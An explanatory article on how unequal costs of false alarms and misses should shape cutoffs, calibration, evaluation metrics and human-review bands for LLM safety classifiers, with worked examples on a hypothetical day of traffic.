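# Unequal error costs in safety classifiers and how they change calibrated confidence bounds

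## What a safety classifier reports and the two ways it can be wrong

A safety classifier is a program that sorts text or images into safe and unsafe. Developers mostly use one to check users' requests before a large language model answers them, or the model's answers before users see them. The application then allows or blocks the text. The classifier can err by flagging something harmless or by letting something harmful through. These errors seldom do equal damage, so a developer who knows which is worse has reason to adjust the classifier accordingly. Doing so requires a few quantities, some of which have conflicting names in the literature.

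### From a request to an action

A safety classifier that filters requests first gives each request a raw score. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a token is a word or part of a word), and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guards for local linguistic contexts, uses the probability of that token as the score. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) computes the score differently. Its guard model masks parts of the text being judged and estimates how likely the text would be under each label, "unsafe" and "safe". The score s is the log-likelihood under "unsafe" minus the log-likelihood under "safe", so a positive score favours "unsafe".

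A raw score has to be converted before it can be used as a probability of harm. Lek and colleagues convert theirs with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is correct if safe and unsafe items are equally common. If only 1 item in 100 is harmful, then by Bayes' rule the odds of harm must be divided by 99, so a score that the sigmoid converts to 0.99 corresponds to a probability of 0.50.

A calibration model closes gaps of this kind. It is a function, fitted on labelled data, that converts the raw score into a probability matching how often requests with that score are harmful. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), which covers forecasting whether camera-guided robots will stay safe, states the usual requirement that events forecast with probability p should occur about a fraction p of the time. If a filter's probabilities are calibrated, about 10%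 of the requests that receive 0.10 are harmful. Real classifiers often don't meet this requirement. Calibration alone also doesn't make a classifier useful. If 1% of requests are harmful, a program that assigns 0.01 to every request is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses "calibrated" in a second sense, to refer to the error rates that a fixed cutoff yields. A filter can keep its intended error rates without producing reliable probabilities.

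The cutoff is the probability of harm above which the filter flags an item, and the action is whatever the application then does. Hassan and Hossain (2026) describe a filter for requests in Bangla in *BanglaVeilGuard*. They trained its classifier on 1,664 prompts and calibrated it on another 348. The filter refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43. If the probability is lower but the classification is uncertain (the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less), the filter marks the prompt for review. It allows all other prompts. They also include a setting with a refusal cutoff of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts.

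A related arrangement is an escalation band, a range of probabilities in which the software sends an item to a reviewer instead of automatically allowing or blocking it. In Hassan and Hossain's experiments, however, no prompt marked for review reached the language model, so the user received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification.

The same output can lead to different actions. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models with a middle label, "controversial", which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its moderation models return both a yes-or-no "flagged" verdict and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. The guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration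 as the company upgrades the underlying model.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a low-compute classifier first screens all traffic and sends any exchange it flags to a stronger classifier instead of triggering a refusal. A mistaken flag at the first stage therefore uses some extra computation, and the user may never notice it.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

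A false alarm is a harmless item that the filter flags as unsafe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a filter that relies on the word "bomb" may flag. A miss is a harmful item that the filter lets through as safe. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, point out that missing a malicious request can expose the system behind the filter to an attack, whereas blocking a benign one mainly makes the system less usable. That loss of usability can affect particular people. Hassan and Hossain found that their filter's main remaining drawback was refusing harmless prompts written in dialect or with noisy spelling.

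Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- false-alarm rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items
- miss rate = harmful items let through ÷ all harmful items

Jawad and colleagues report the miss rate and the "benign pass rate", which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the share of harmless queries its system refused during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

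The miss rate and false-alarm rate alone don't determine what share of flagged items are harmful. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all screened items that are harmful, which can be tiny in real traffic. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. A detector with a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 1% each would find 495 of those 500 messages. It would also flag 9,995 of the others, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

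Benchmarks don't show this, because their makers choose the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Of the 354 prompts in Hassan and Hossain's test set, 204 (58%) are unsafe. That share reflects how they composed the set, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the base rate of unsafe prompts among people who write to chatbots in Bangla.

### Type I, type II and papers that swap them

The null hypothesis is the default claim that evidence has to overturn. If that claim is "this item is safe", a false alarm is a type I error, or false positive, and a miss is a type II error, or false negative. Lek and colleagues also test "safe" as the null hypothesis against "unsafe" as the alternative.

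Robotics papers can use the opposite convention. Mao and colleagues predict whether a robot will remain safe, so "safe" is their positive class, and a false positive is an unsafe situation that the predictor labelled safe. One of their predictors for a simulated racing car has a false-positive rate of 27% when predicting 60 steps ahead. In the terms above, that is a miss rate, meaning that the predictor labels 27% of unsafe situations safe. A reader who mistook it for a false-alarm rate would think the predictor was too cautious.

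Neyman–Pearson classification caps one error rate and then makes the other as small as possible. The capped error is always called type I, so researchers assign class 0 to the group whose misclassification would be worse. In *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the example of a bank that screens loan applicants. They make defaulters class 0 because accepting a defaulter costs the bank more than turning away a sound borrower. A type I error is then a defaulter classified as a non-defaulter. While developing their algorithm, they avoid the terms "false positive" and "false negative" because class 0 could be either the positive or the negative class. Under their convention, if a safety filter's operator considers misses the worse error, a miss would be a type I error instead of the usual type II.

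### A day of traffic

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Its classifier is well calibrated, and the requests fall into six groups by the probability of harm it assigns.

| Calibrated probability | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
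| 0.02 | 4,000 | 80 | 3,920 |
| about 0.0009 | 93,800 | 80 | 93,720 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |

With a cutoff of 0.50, the filter flags the top two groups, a total of 700 requests. Of these, 590 are harmful and 110 are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is 110 out of 99,000 harmless requests, or 0.11%, and the miss rate is 410 out of 1,000 harmful requests, or 41%. With a cutoff of 0.05, the filter flags 2,200 requests. Misses fall to 160 (16%) and false alarms rise to 1,360 (1.4%). The classifier and its probabilities are the same in both cases. No sensible cutoff would catch the 80 harmful requests in the bottom group, because that would mean flagging all the traffic.

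To choose between the two settings, an operator has to put a cost on each error. The cost ratio, r, is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm, so equal costs mean r = 1. The expected cost is the average cost of errors per screened item, with each error weighted by its cost and its frequency. If one false alarm is the unit of cost and b is the base rate, then

expected cost = (1 − b) × false-alarm rate + r × b × miss rate.

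### Three things called a "confidence bound"

The phrase "confidence bound" can refer to at least three objects in this setting, and a change in r acts differently on each.

A confidence bound can mean a cutoff on reported confidence, the point at which the action changes. Hassan and Hossain's 0.43 and 0.35 are bounds in this sense, and so are the two edges of an escalation band. An operator chooses these numbers, and a short formula gives the cutoff directly from the error costs. The higher the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, the lower the cutoff should be. The operator can move it without new data or changes to the classifier.

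A confidence bound can also mean an interval around an estimated probability. Suppose the 0.10 in the table came from a sample of 1,000 labelled requests, 100 of them harmful. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.12. Mao and colleagues compute such a range for their robots and call it "an interval on confidence, rather than a confidence interval". They sort the predictions into bins of equal size, resample each bin many times, and record the gap between the average prediction and the share of outcomes that were safe. The bound for each bin is a margin wide enough to cover 95% of those gaps. For the racing car the margin averaged 0.092, so a forecast of 0.80 would typically come with a range of about 0.71 to 0.89.

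The width of an ordinary interval of this kind depends on the amount of data and on how far predictions differ from outcomes. Error costs affect neither, so changing r does not change the interval. An operator who fears misses may still act on the end of the interval nearer to harm. A designer may also report a cost-weighted estimate, which is a probability deliberately shifted toward the side where an error does less harm. Such an estimate can be useful, but users need to know that it no longer matches observed frequency.

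A certified bound is an upper limit on an error rate or on expected cost, computed from a finite labelled sample, that holds with a stated confidence. Jawad and colleagues choose the filter that passes the most benign traffic among those whose miss rate stays below a preset limit. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound. If a filter misses k of m harmful examples, the upper limit on its miss rate at confidence 1 − β is the 1 − β quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. With no misses, this reduces to 1 − β^(1/m), so a filter that catches all of 300 harmful examples has a certified miss rate of at most 1.0% at 95% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the 300 examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future harmful requests.

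That 95% means that, across repeated samples, the confidence limit falls below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time. The 0.95 in the top row of the table is a separate figure, the share of harmful requests in one group. The null hypothesis also differs in the tests that Jawad and colleagues use to certify a filter. There, the null is that the configuration exceeds the allowed miss rate, so a type I error means approving a filter that misses too much.

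The value of r affects which miss rate an operator should accept and where the cutoff is set, which determines the filter to be certified. Once the cutoff is fixed, r has no effect on a certified miss rate, but it directly affects a certified bound on expected cost because it multiplies the miss term, including the uncertainty about how many harmful requests get through.

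## Where equal costs are assumed without being stated

An operator's cutoff implies a cost ratio r, even if the operator never chose one. Letting through an item whose probability of harm is p costs r × p on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p, so a cutoff of 0.50 corresponds to r = 1 and a cutoff of 0.10 to r = 9. Developers often keep a default cutoff or pick the one that maximizes a metric such as accuracy or F1, and the cost ratio this implies isn't always 1.

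### Default cutoffs

Most classifiers assign an item to whichever label is more probable, which with two labels means a cutoff of 0.5. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that this rule is optimal only if all errors cost the same. A guard model's operator may not see a probability at all, because, as *TWGuard* points out, these models return a discrete token with a fixed decision threshold.

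A cutoff of 0.5 implies equal costs only if the score is a calibrated probability. When 1% of requests are harmful, a request that Lek and colleagues' sigmoid conversion scores at exactly 0.5 has a 1% chance of being harmful. An operator who flags everything above 0.5 is then acting as if one miss cost as much as 99 false alarms, even though the cutoff looks neutral.

Defaults also differ a great deal between products. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi measured how often five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation model, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) rejected paraphrases of 150 benign prompts at their default cutoffs. The rejection rates ranged from 5% to 92%. These rates are probably far above what ordinary users would experience, because the prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, and XSTest consists partly of harmless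 prompts that look dangerous. The spread matters more than the level, because an operator who switches from one of these products to another and keeps the default may drastically change the balance of errors without having decided to.

Punjabi then set a separate cutoff for each prompt to cap false alarms. The false-alarm rate on benign content fell to 11–23%, but detection of the attacks in JailbreakBench, another public test set, also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. The value of r determines whether the new cutoffs are an improvement.

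### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. It counts every error the same, so the cutoff that maximises it is the one for r = 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness), with a share above 50% at both.

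In the example of 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, a filter that flags nothing is 99.00% accurate. A cutoff of 0.50 raises accuracy to 99.48%. A cutoff of 0.05 lowers it to 98.48%, worse than having no filter, even though it catches 840 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Compared with the 0.50 cutoff, it prevents 250 misses but adds 1,250 false alarms, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is more than five times as bad as a false alarm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) similarly warns that when classifiers predict risky behaviour by AI agents and most records are harmless, correct negatives can keep accuracy high despite substantial missed risk.

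### Equal weight per error or per rate

A common remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. Maximising it is the same as minimising the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. This also looks like equal treatment, but it applies to the rates and not to the errors. In the example, one more false alarm adds 1/99,000 to the sum and one more miss adds 1/1,000, so each miss weighs as much as 99 false alarms. In general the implied cost ratio is

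r = (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate,

which is 19 at a base rate of 5% and 999 at 0.1%. It equals 1 only when half of all items are harmful.

Medical statistics has an older version of this confusion. Researchers set cutoffs on diagnostic tests using Youden's index, introduced in 1950, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Youden wrote that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only if half the population has the disease. At a prevalence of 25%, one missed patient lowers the index as much as three false alarms. At 75%, it takes three missed patients to lower it as much as one false alarm. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and in women because the disease is more common in men.

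Smits does defend the index for some uses. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a heavy weight on misses makes sense. The same reasoning could apply to the first stage of Anthropic's system, where a flag only sends an exchange to a stronger classifier.

The equal error rate, a related summary, is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate. At a base rate of 1%, equal rates mean 99 false alarms for every miss. The table compares three rules that sound even-handed, using the same classifier and the same day of traffic.

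| Rule for the cutoff | Requests flagged | False alarms | Misses | Implied r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fewest errors (accuracy) | 700 | 110 | 410 | 1 |
| Lowest sum of the two rates | 6,200 | 5,280 | 80 | 99 |
| Equal error rates | about 8,640 | about 7,710 | about 78 | about 1,170 |

To reach equal error rates (7.8% each), the filter has to flag part of the bottom group, in which only 80 of 93,800 requests are harmful. That is worthwhile only if a miss is as bad as about 1,170 false alarms. The equal error rate can be used to compare classifiers without running a filter at that point. But Ferrer notes that the metric leaves out the problem of choosing a cutoff, because it stays the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. A badly miscalibrated classifier can therefore have an excellent equal error rate.

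Weights on error rates can mislead readers even when developers state them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe small classifiers that read the internal activations of Google's Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They choose each cutoff by minimising a weighted combination of false-alarm and miss rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in unrelated traffic. This weighting doesn't imply that they consider a single false alarm worse than a single miss. If a developer weighted the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, each miss would still count as much as 9.9 false alarms at a base rate of 1%.

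### What a balanced test set hides

On a test set where half the examples are harmful, weighting every error equally gives the same result as weighting the false positive and false negative rates equally. The two weightings differ on real traffic, which is not usually half harmful, so using a balanced benchmark involves a judgement about error costs that its users may not notice.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven public safety datasets into a benchmark of about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. Hu asks every general-purpose model the same question, whether the content should be flagged. Hu balances the benchmark so that a model can't look strong by flagging everything, and so that false alarms and misses get equal weight. The first reason is sound, but the balance gives the two errors equal weight only on the test set.

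The results show how much an accuracy figure can conceal. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign content and missed 8% of harmful content, whereas OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Their accuracies (54% and 68%) don't reveal which way either model errs. Stronger models show the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |
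| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |

On the balanced set, Gemma-2-9B has the lower error cost of these two once a miss is weighted as more than 1.24 false alarms. If the same error rates held in traffic with a base rate of 1%, a miss would have to be weighted as more than 122 false alarms.

Hu also compares models by expected cost. OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of all harmful content, yet at a base rate of 1% it has the lowest expected cost of the six general-purpose models, even when a miss counts as much as ten false alarms. With that base rate and cost ratio, though, an operator would do better with no filter, because letting everything through has an expected cost of 0.10 per item, compared with about 0.15 for OLMo-2-7B. To catch such cases, Ferrer recommends dividing the classifier's expected cost by that of the best rule that makes the same decision for every input. A result above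 1 means the classifier does worse than that rule at those costs.

Dedicated guard models had lower false alarm rates, between 4% and 19%. Their miss rates ranged from 11% for WildGuard to 50% for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm.

These figures shouldn't be applied to live traffic as they stand, because the datasets include prompts written to provoke false alarms. Dropping any one of the seven datasets left the ranking by error direction unchanged. But when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B's miss rate on a dataset of moral judgements fell from 80% to 2%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. An untuned model's implied cost ratio can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice such as the order of two answer options.

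### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags). In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × harmful items caught ÷ (2 × harmful items caught + false alarms + misses).

It remains a standard metric for guard models. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes it as a "balanced measure" of the trade-off between precision and recall. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, calls it a "reliable indicator" of correct safety judgements but also reports the two error rates.

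F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, but the cutoff that maximises it is not the cutoff for equal costs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated probabilities, the best cutoff is half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the cutoff never exceeds 0.5, and it falls as the classifier gets worse. In the running example the best F1 is 0.69, which gives a cutoff of 0.35 and an implied r of about 1.9. A weaker classifier with a best F1 of 0.20 would get a cutoff of 0.10 and an implied r of 9. The implied relative cost of a miss therefore depends on the quality of the classifier rather than on how much damage a miss does. At the extreme, a classifier that gives every item the same probability gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything.

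Ferrer shows that F1 penalizes misses more than false alarms by comparing classifiers that each make 90 errors on 1,000 items, 100 of which belong to the class to be detected. F1 is 0.69 if all the errors are false alarms, 0.55 if half are misses, and 0.18 if all are misses. Even for an operator who wants misses to count more, Ferrer recommends assigning them a higher cost explicitly, so that others can see and dispute it.

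### AUROC and fixed false-alarm rates

A ROC curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff varies. The area under it, AUROC, is the average share caught over false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. AUROC is popular largely because it doesn't require choosing a cutoff.

AUROC depends mostly on performance at high false-alarm rates. About 95% of the example classifier's AUROC of 0.954 comes from false-alarm rates above 5.3%, where the filter would flag more than 5,280 harmless requests a day. Suppose a rival classifier is identical except that it scores 460 harmless requests higher than any harmful one. Its AUROC is almost the same, at 0.951, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.11% it catches no harmful requests, while the original catches 59% of them.

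AUROC also implies assumptions about costs. Flores and colleagues restate the statistician David Hand's result that, for calibrated scores, AUROC corresponds to an average of expected costs in which the model's own scores determine the weight of each cost ratio. In the example, 93.8% of requests have a probability of about 0.0009, so that share of the weight falls on a cost ratio of about 1,170. A different classifier would weight the cost ratios differently on the same traffic. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls AUROC incoherent when decisions about an item depend only on its own score and the cutoff.

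*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) defends AUROC by showing that it measures expected loss for an operator who fixes the share of items to flag and lets the cutoff follow from that. A team that can review a set number of items a day works roughly this way. In one of the paper's examples, model A has a higher AUROC than model B (0.79 against 0.67) and a lower expected loss when the operator chooses the share to flag, but model B has the lower loss at a fixed cutoff of 0.5. The result holds if every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, but few operators of a safety filter would consider flagging half of their traffic.

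One proposal from research on privacy attacks is to report a classifier's detection rate at a few low false-alarm rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The classifier in the example would score about 56%, 80% and 91% (interpolated within the groups). The rival would score 0%, 80% and 91%, so its weakness at the 0.1% false-alarm rate, which AUROC hid, is obvious. This is a clear improvement on AUROC for filters that screen mostly harmless traffic.

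Reporting at fixed false-alarm rates still involves a cost judgement. For this classifier, the three points are optimal when a miss costs about 0.43, 9 and 49 times as much as a false alarm, so the figure at 0.1% is relevant only to an operator who thinks a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss. Ferrer objects to fixed-rate reporting because the implied costs change with every classifier and dataset, and because a cutoff that yields 1% on one dataset will yield a different rate on the next. Ferrer would use a baseline system to find the cost weight that matches the target rate, then keep that weight for every system in the comparison.

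### The case for equal costs

There are decent reasons to treat the errors alike. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, criticise accuracy at length but grant that it "offers a form of neutrality". The maker of a benchmark doesn't know whether a guard model will protect a homework app for children or an assistant for security engineers, whose legitimate requests can look like attacks. There is no agreed cost for a harmful answer, and a benchmark that assumed r = 50 would impose one group's view on everyone. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on Youden's index, similarly argues that in medicine, which error matters more is a clinical decision, not a statistical one. Smits adds that a test in early development doesn't need a cutoff yet, and that a measure such as AUROC is suitable then.

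These arguments are better reasons to leave r open than to set it to 1. A developer can publish both error rates at several cutoffs, or release the score for every item as Hu did, so that each operator can apply their own costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues suggest averaging expected cost over a plausible range of cost ratios when the exact value is unknown. Equal costs can be one entry in such a report but are a poor choice for the only one, particularly when the reader can't tell whether "equal" refers to errors or to rates.

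Assuming equal costs is harmless when the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests well. If every request had a probability of harm above 0.95 or below 0.001, any cost ratio between about 0.05 and 999 would lead to the same decisions. The assumption also doesn't affect which of two classifiers ranks higher if one's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout, because that classifier is better whatever the costs. An operator would need to check either condition on real traffic, since a classifier that separates requests well on a benchmark may not do so when users disguise them.

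The classifier in the running example doesn't separate requests that well. A cutoff of 0.50 is still best when the cost ratio r is between 0.43 and 2.3, so an operator who believes a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm loses nothing by assuming equal costs. But 330 of the 1,000 harmful requests have probabilities between 0.02 and 0.30, and when r is between about 2.3 and 49, the number of these requests the filter should stop depends on r.

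## From a cost ratio to a cutoff and an escalation band

An operator who has a cost ratio can find the cutoff with one line of algebra and add a reviewer with one more. Both calculations rely on calibrated probabilities. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) restates the general result behind them: if the probabilities are calibrated, always choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is optimal on average, whatever the costs are.

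### The cutoff

Take a request whose probability of harm is p, and use one false alarm as the unit of cost. Flagging the request is a mistake if it is harmless, so flagging costs 1 − p on average. Allowing it is a mistake if it is harmful, so allowing costs r × p. The filter should flag the request when flagging costs less:

1 − p < r × p, which is the same as p > 1 ÷ (1 + r).

The cutoff is therefore 0.5 at r = 1, 0.048 at r = 20 and 0.0099 at r = 100. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) applies the same formula to medical screening with r = 2, where the cutoff is one third, and shows that poor calibration can cancel the benefit of a lower cutoff. In its example, an overconfident model estimates a risk of 0.23 for a group of patients whose true risk is 0.40, so they are still classified as healthy even though their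 true risk is above the cutoff.

At high cost ratios the rule flags many requests that are probably harmless. On average, nine out of ten requests with p = 0.10 are harmless and one is harmful. Flagging all ten therefore produces nine false alarms, whereas allowing them misses one harmful request, which at r = 20 counts as much as 20 false alarms. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that declines a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

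The formula omits the base rate b because a calibrated probability already accounts for it. If the classifier instead reports a likelihood ratio (how many times likelier the text is under "unsafe" than under "safe"), the threshold depends on b. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) gives that threshold, in the notation used here, as (1 − b) ÷ (r × b), which is 4.95 for a base rate of 1% and r = 20. The score that Lek and colleagues compute is the logarithm of such a ratio, so if it is accurate, an operator should flag requests that score above 1.6. At r = 1, the score threshold would be 4.6.

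### Costs for correct decisions

The derivation so far assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan gives the general form, with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes:

cutoff = (false alarm − correct pass) ÷ (false alarm − correct pass + miss − correct flag).

The cutoff is still 1 ÷ (1 + r) if r is the extra cost of misclassifying a harmful item divided by the extra cost of misclassifying a harmless one. Suppose a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms, and a correct flag costs as much as 2 because someone has to write a report. Then r is 18 and the cutoff rises slightly, to 0.053. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the cutoff, so an operator doesn't need to estimate the cost of a harmful answer in dollars. The formula requires each error to cost more than the corresponding correct decision. If flagging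 a harmless request cost no more than passing it, the best policy would be to flag everything.

Costs can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses it $20 if the payment is legitimate. The formula then gives a cutoff of 0.23 for a payment of $50 and 0.038 for one of $1,000. A safety filter can similarly use a separate r for each category of harm, with a lower cutoff for help with weapons than for insults.

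Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent baselines. A widely used German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a bad borrower, 1 to refusing a good one, and 0 to either correct decision. But refusing any applicant leaves the bank's money unchanged, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost, and the profit on a good loan should be a negative cost. This mistake doesn't change any decision, because the cutoff for refusing a loan is 1/6 under either set of costs, but it distorts comparisons between different groups of customers. A bank with four good loans is better off by 8 than a bank with one case of each of the four outcomes, yet the published costs give a difference of 6. An operator comparing the filter's total cost in two months could be misled in the same way if the share of harmful traffic had changed.

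### The cost of a day's traffic

The table applies four cutoffs to the running example of 100,000 requests a day. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Cutoff | False alarms | Misses | Daily cost at r = 1 | Daily cost at r = 20 | Daily cost at r = 100 | Best when r is between |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.50 | 110 | 410 | 520 | 8,310 | 41,110 | 0.43 and 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 460 | 260 | 720 | 5,660 | 26,460 | 2.3 and 9 |
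| 0.048 | 1,360 | 160 | 1,520 | 4,560 | 17,360 | 9 and 49 |
| 0.0099 | 5,280 | 80 | 5,360 | 6,880 | 13,280 | 49 and about 1,170 |

If the cost ratio r is 20, lowering the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.048 reduces the daily cost from 8,310 to 4,560, which is about 0.046 per request. If r is really 1, the same change almost triples the cost. At r = 100, the best cutoff is 0.0099, but the daily cost is still 13,280. Of that, 8,000 comes from the 80 harmful requests in the bottom group, which only a better classifier could separate from harmless traffic.

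### How precise the ratio has to be

An operator who can't say whether a miss is 12 or 40 times as bad as a false alarm doesn't need to decide. The 0.048 cutoff is best for any ratio from 9 to 49, because no group of requests has a probability between 0.02 and 0.10.

A wrong decision costs more the further p is from the correct cutoff. *StateComp* (2026) derives the extra cost for a different choice, whether an AI agent should compress part of its history. With a false alarm as the unit, it is

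extra cost of a wrong decision = (1 + r) × the distance between p and the correct cutoff.

Suppose r is 20 but the operator believes it is 8 and sets the cutoff at 0.11. The filter then allows the 1,000 requests with p = 0.10, which adds 1.1 per request and raises the daily cost by 1,100, or 24%. If the operator instead believes r is 60, the filter flags the 4,000 requests with p = 0.02, which adds 2,320 a day. But if r is really 10, believing it is 8 adds only 100 a day (3%), because allowing and flagging cost nearly the same at p = 0.10.

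The range from 9 to 49 is wide partly because the example has only six groups. With continuous scores, any change in r affects some requests, but a small change affects only those near the cutoff, where a wrong decision adds little cost. Classifiers tested on small samples also have wide ranges. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) uses the convex hull of the ROC curve, the outer boundary made by joining the curve's best points with straight lines. Each corner of the hull is the best operating point for a range of cost ratios. For the paper's diabetes classifier, the slopes on either side of one corner imply that a single cutoff is best for any ratio between about 1.7 and 4.9.

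### Adding a reviewer

An operator with a reviewer can send an item for review instead of allowing or blocking it. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rejection rule and how the error rate depends on the share of items rejected.

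Suppose a review costs c false alarms and the reviewer is always right. Reviewing a request is cheaper than allowing it when c < r × p, and cheaper than flagging it when c < 1 − p. The escalation band therefore runs

from p = c ÷ r to p = 1 − c.

If a review has 0.2 times the cost of a false alarm, the band at r = 1 runs from 0.2 to 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the same review cost to illustrate Chow's rule for equal error costs. At r = 20 the band runs from 0.01 to 0.8. Only the lower edge moves, because r is the cost of a miss and automatic flagging can't cause a miss.

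Charoenphakdee and colleagues also show that a band is equivalent to two ordinary cutoffs, so the operator needs to know only which side of each edge a request falls on. With an upper edge of 0.8, for example, p = 0.88 and p = 0.96 lead to the same decision. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, describe an equivalent procedure that first finds the automatic action with the lower expected cost, then sends the item to review if that cost is higher than the cost of a review. For a request with p = 0.10 at r = 20, that action is to flag it, at an expected cost of 0.9. This is more than the review cost of 0.2, so the request goes to a reviewer.

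The next table shows what four policies cost per day when r is 20.

| Policy | Reviews | False alarms | Misses | Daily cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cutoff 0.50, no reviewer | 0 | 110 | 410 | 8,310 |
| Cutoff 0.048, no reviewer | 0 | 1,360 | 160 | 4,560 |
| Band 0.2 to 0.8 | 800 | 20 | 260 | 5,380 |
| Band 0.01 to 0.8 | 5,800 | 20 | 80 | 2,780 |

The correct band reduces the daily cost to 2,780 and requires 5,800 reviews, or 5.8% of all traffic. The band for equal costs does worse than the right cutoff with no reviewers, because it automatically allows the 1,000 requests with p = 0.10, of which 100 are harmful.

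The pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) instead escalates requests within a fixed margin on either side of the cutoff. The paper recommends resetting the margin when the cutoff moves away from 0.5. For a cutoff of 0.15 it suggests 0.05, so requests between 0.10 and 0.20 go to the next stage. This limits the number of escalations, but the best band isn't symmetric when r is high. In the example, a margin of 0.038 around the 0.048 cutoff gives the correct lower edge, but the upper edge of 0.086 is too low. Only the 4,000 requests with p = 0.02 go to reviewers, and the daily cost is 3,760 instead of 2,780.

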